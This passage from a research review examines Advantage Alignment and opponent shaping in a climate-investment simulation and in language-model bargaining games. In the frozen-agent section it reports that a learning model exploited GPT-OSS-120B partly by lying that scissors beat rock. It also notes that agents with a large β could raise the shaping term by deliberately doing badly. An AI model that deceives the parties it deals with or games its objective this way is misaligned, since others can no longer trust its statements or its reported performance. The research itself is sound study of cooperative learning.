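The agents with β = 2 did best as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them. The guards with β = 1 got the top evaluation score. They preserved their bushes by keeping all other agents out, including those that had behaved well, which is closer to defending property than to tit-for-tat.

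### Investment under climate risk

Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a 100-year simulation that has five companies and three investors by default. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and each investor decides which companies to fund. Climate damage hurts every company, so each would prefer the others to pay for reducing the risk.

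The original simulation was not much of a dilemma. Even when investors cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores, the outcome barely changed. The researchers proved, for a simplified version, that private and collective interests conflict only when the effectiveness of mitigation spending falls within a middle range. Below that range, spending benefits nobody, and above it, each company gains by paying for mitigation alone.

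The simulation therefore makes mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original calibration, which was based on estimates of the real cost of limiting warming to 1.5°C. This change makes it a better test of learning methods but a poor guide to climate policy.

In the modified version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than any of the PPO agents, including those with environmental incentives. It spent the least on mitigation yet reached the lowest climate risk possible in the simulation, 0.48. Its companies shared the cost and spent mainly when risk was rising, whereas selfish PPO agents spent too much, at erratic times. Because selfish agents in a social dilemma normally contribute too little, the improvement seems to come more from better coordination than from overcoming the temptation to let others pay.

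Parameter sharing also complicates the comparison. In the Advantage Alignment runs, all companies shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another. The PPO agents had separate parameters because sharing made them perform worse. So each method ran in its best configuration, but shared parameters may make it easier to divide costs evenly.

#### Cooperation from a lagging estimate

Duque and colleagues offer an explanation that weakens the case for shaping in this environment. An agent measures its advantages against a network's estimate of its expected return. Early in training, the agent improves faster than the network can follow, so its actions look better than average even when they aren't. If b is the average of the bracketed sum in the formula above, the agent in effect maximises

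own advantage + βγb × (sum of the others' advantages)

plus a remainder that averages out the bias. With the settings used here, βγ is 0.18, so at b = 5.6 the agent would value everyone's reward as much as its own. The effect fades as the network catches up, but by then the agents may have settled into cooperation.

Advantage Alignment's bias towards others' rewards can't fully explain its high total wealth, which it kept with up to ten agents, because training PPO agents directly on the combined reward worked badly with more than two companies and two investors. But, as with PBOS, the bias makes the cooperation weaker evidence about self-interested learners.

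### Language models that bargain

Piche and colleagues ran a test without this bias. They compared each return with the average return of other games that shared the same random events, so the advantages in each group of games summed to zero. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on three ten-round games.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B. In another, Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls whose values are public. In the third, Trust-and-Split, each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then bid for the coins. Both see the hands and bids before the next round, so a player who was lied to can retaliate.

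Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three games, even though every model started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. With Advantage Alignment, pairs averaged 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth 3. The table gives both players' scores in the other two games.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
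|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | About 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The agents lose little to defectors and gain a lot from each other, which is good evidence of reciprocity. Piche and colleagues put the Split No-Comm result at 86% of the maximum payoff, but mutual defection already yields 65%. Measured from mutual defection, the agents achieve about 60% of the possible gain in both games.

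Failed runs explain much of the shortfall. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in constant defection, so the other six must have averaged about 46, or 84% of the possible gain. Those two runs may also explain why the agents appear to exploit cooperators in that game. If the failed agents scored like the trained defectors, the other six earned about 43 against a cooperator, close to the cooperator's own score of about 44. In Split No-Comm, some exploitation remains after the same calculation.

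Removing the shaping term returned the agents to greedy play in all three games, but the term wasn't sufficient by itself. Split No-Comm also required training against stored copies of earlier agents, and Trust-and-Split required the comparison between matched games.

#### A new learner against a frozen agent

Piche and colleagues also froze each trained agent and let a new model learn to play Trust-and-Split against it. The new model learned to cooperate and couldn't gain an advantage. This is a harder test than playing against a scripted defector. The same kind of learner did exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model running with low reasoning effort, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

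The training method itself was less robust. When the researchers used the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. They hadn't tuned the settings for that model, so the method might still work with it, but the failure shows that the method is sensitive to the starting model.

### Which changes did the experiments test?

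None of these studies reports how cooperation changes with the learning rate.

| Experiment | Starting policy | Learning rate | Opponents in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper, "in the Matrix" | New opponent in each of 100 runs | Tuned, then fixed | Naive learners and, in cross-play, other shapers |
| Advantage Alignment, negotiation | Ten seeds | Fixed | Scripted players and PPO agents |
| Advantage Alignment, Commons Harvest | Best of ten seeds | Fixed | Two greedy agents |
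| Advantage Alignment, investment | Ten seeds | Fixed | Only agents trained together |
| Advantage Alignment, language models | Eight seeds of one model, three of another | Fixed | Cooperators, defectors and a new learner |

The Shaper researchers considered four learning rates for the opponent but published results only for the best settings. When they let opponents learn for longer, up to 1,000 episodes, the scores barely changed, at 21.94 for Shaper and 22.40 for its opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* varied the opponent's starting policy more deliberately, but only in matrix games.

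Advantage Alignment has no look-ahead rate to tune, but β needs similar care. Researchers set it to 0.2 for investment, 1 for Commons Harvest and 3 for negotiation. In each of their games, Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play. When β was too large, their agents could increase the shaping term by doing badly themselves, because the product of the two players' advantages is positive when both are negative.
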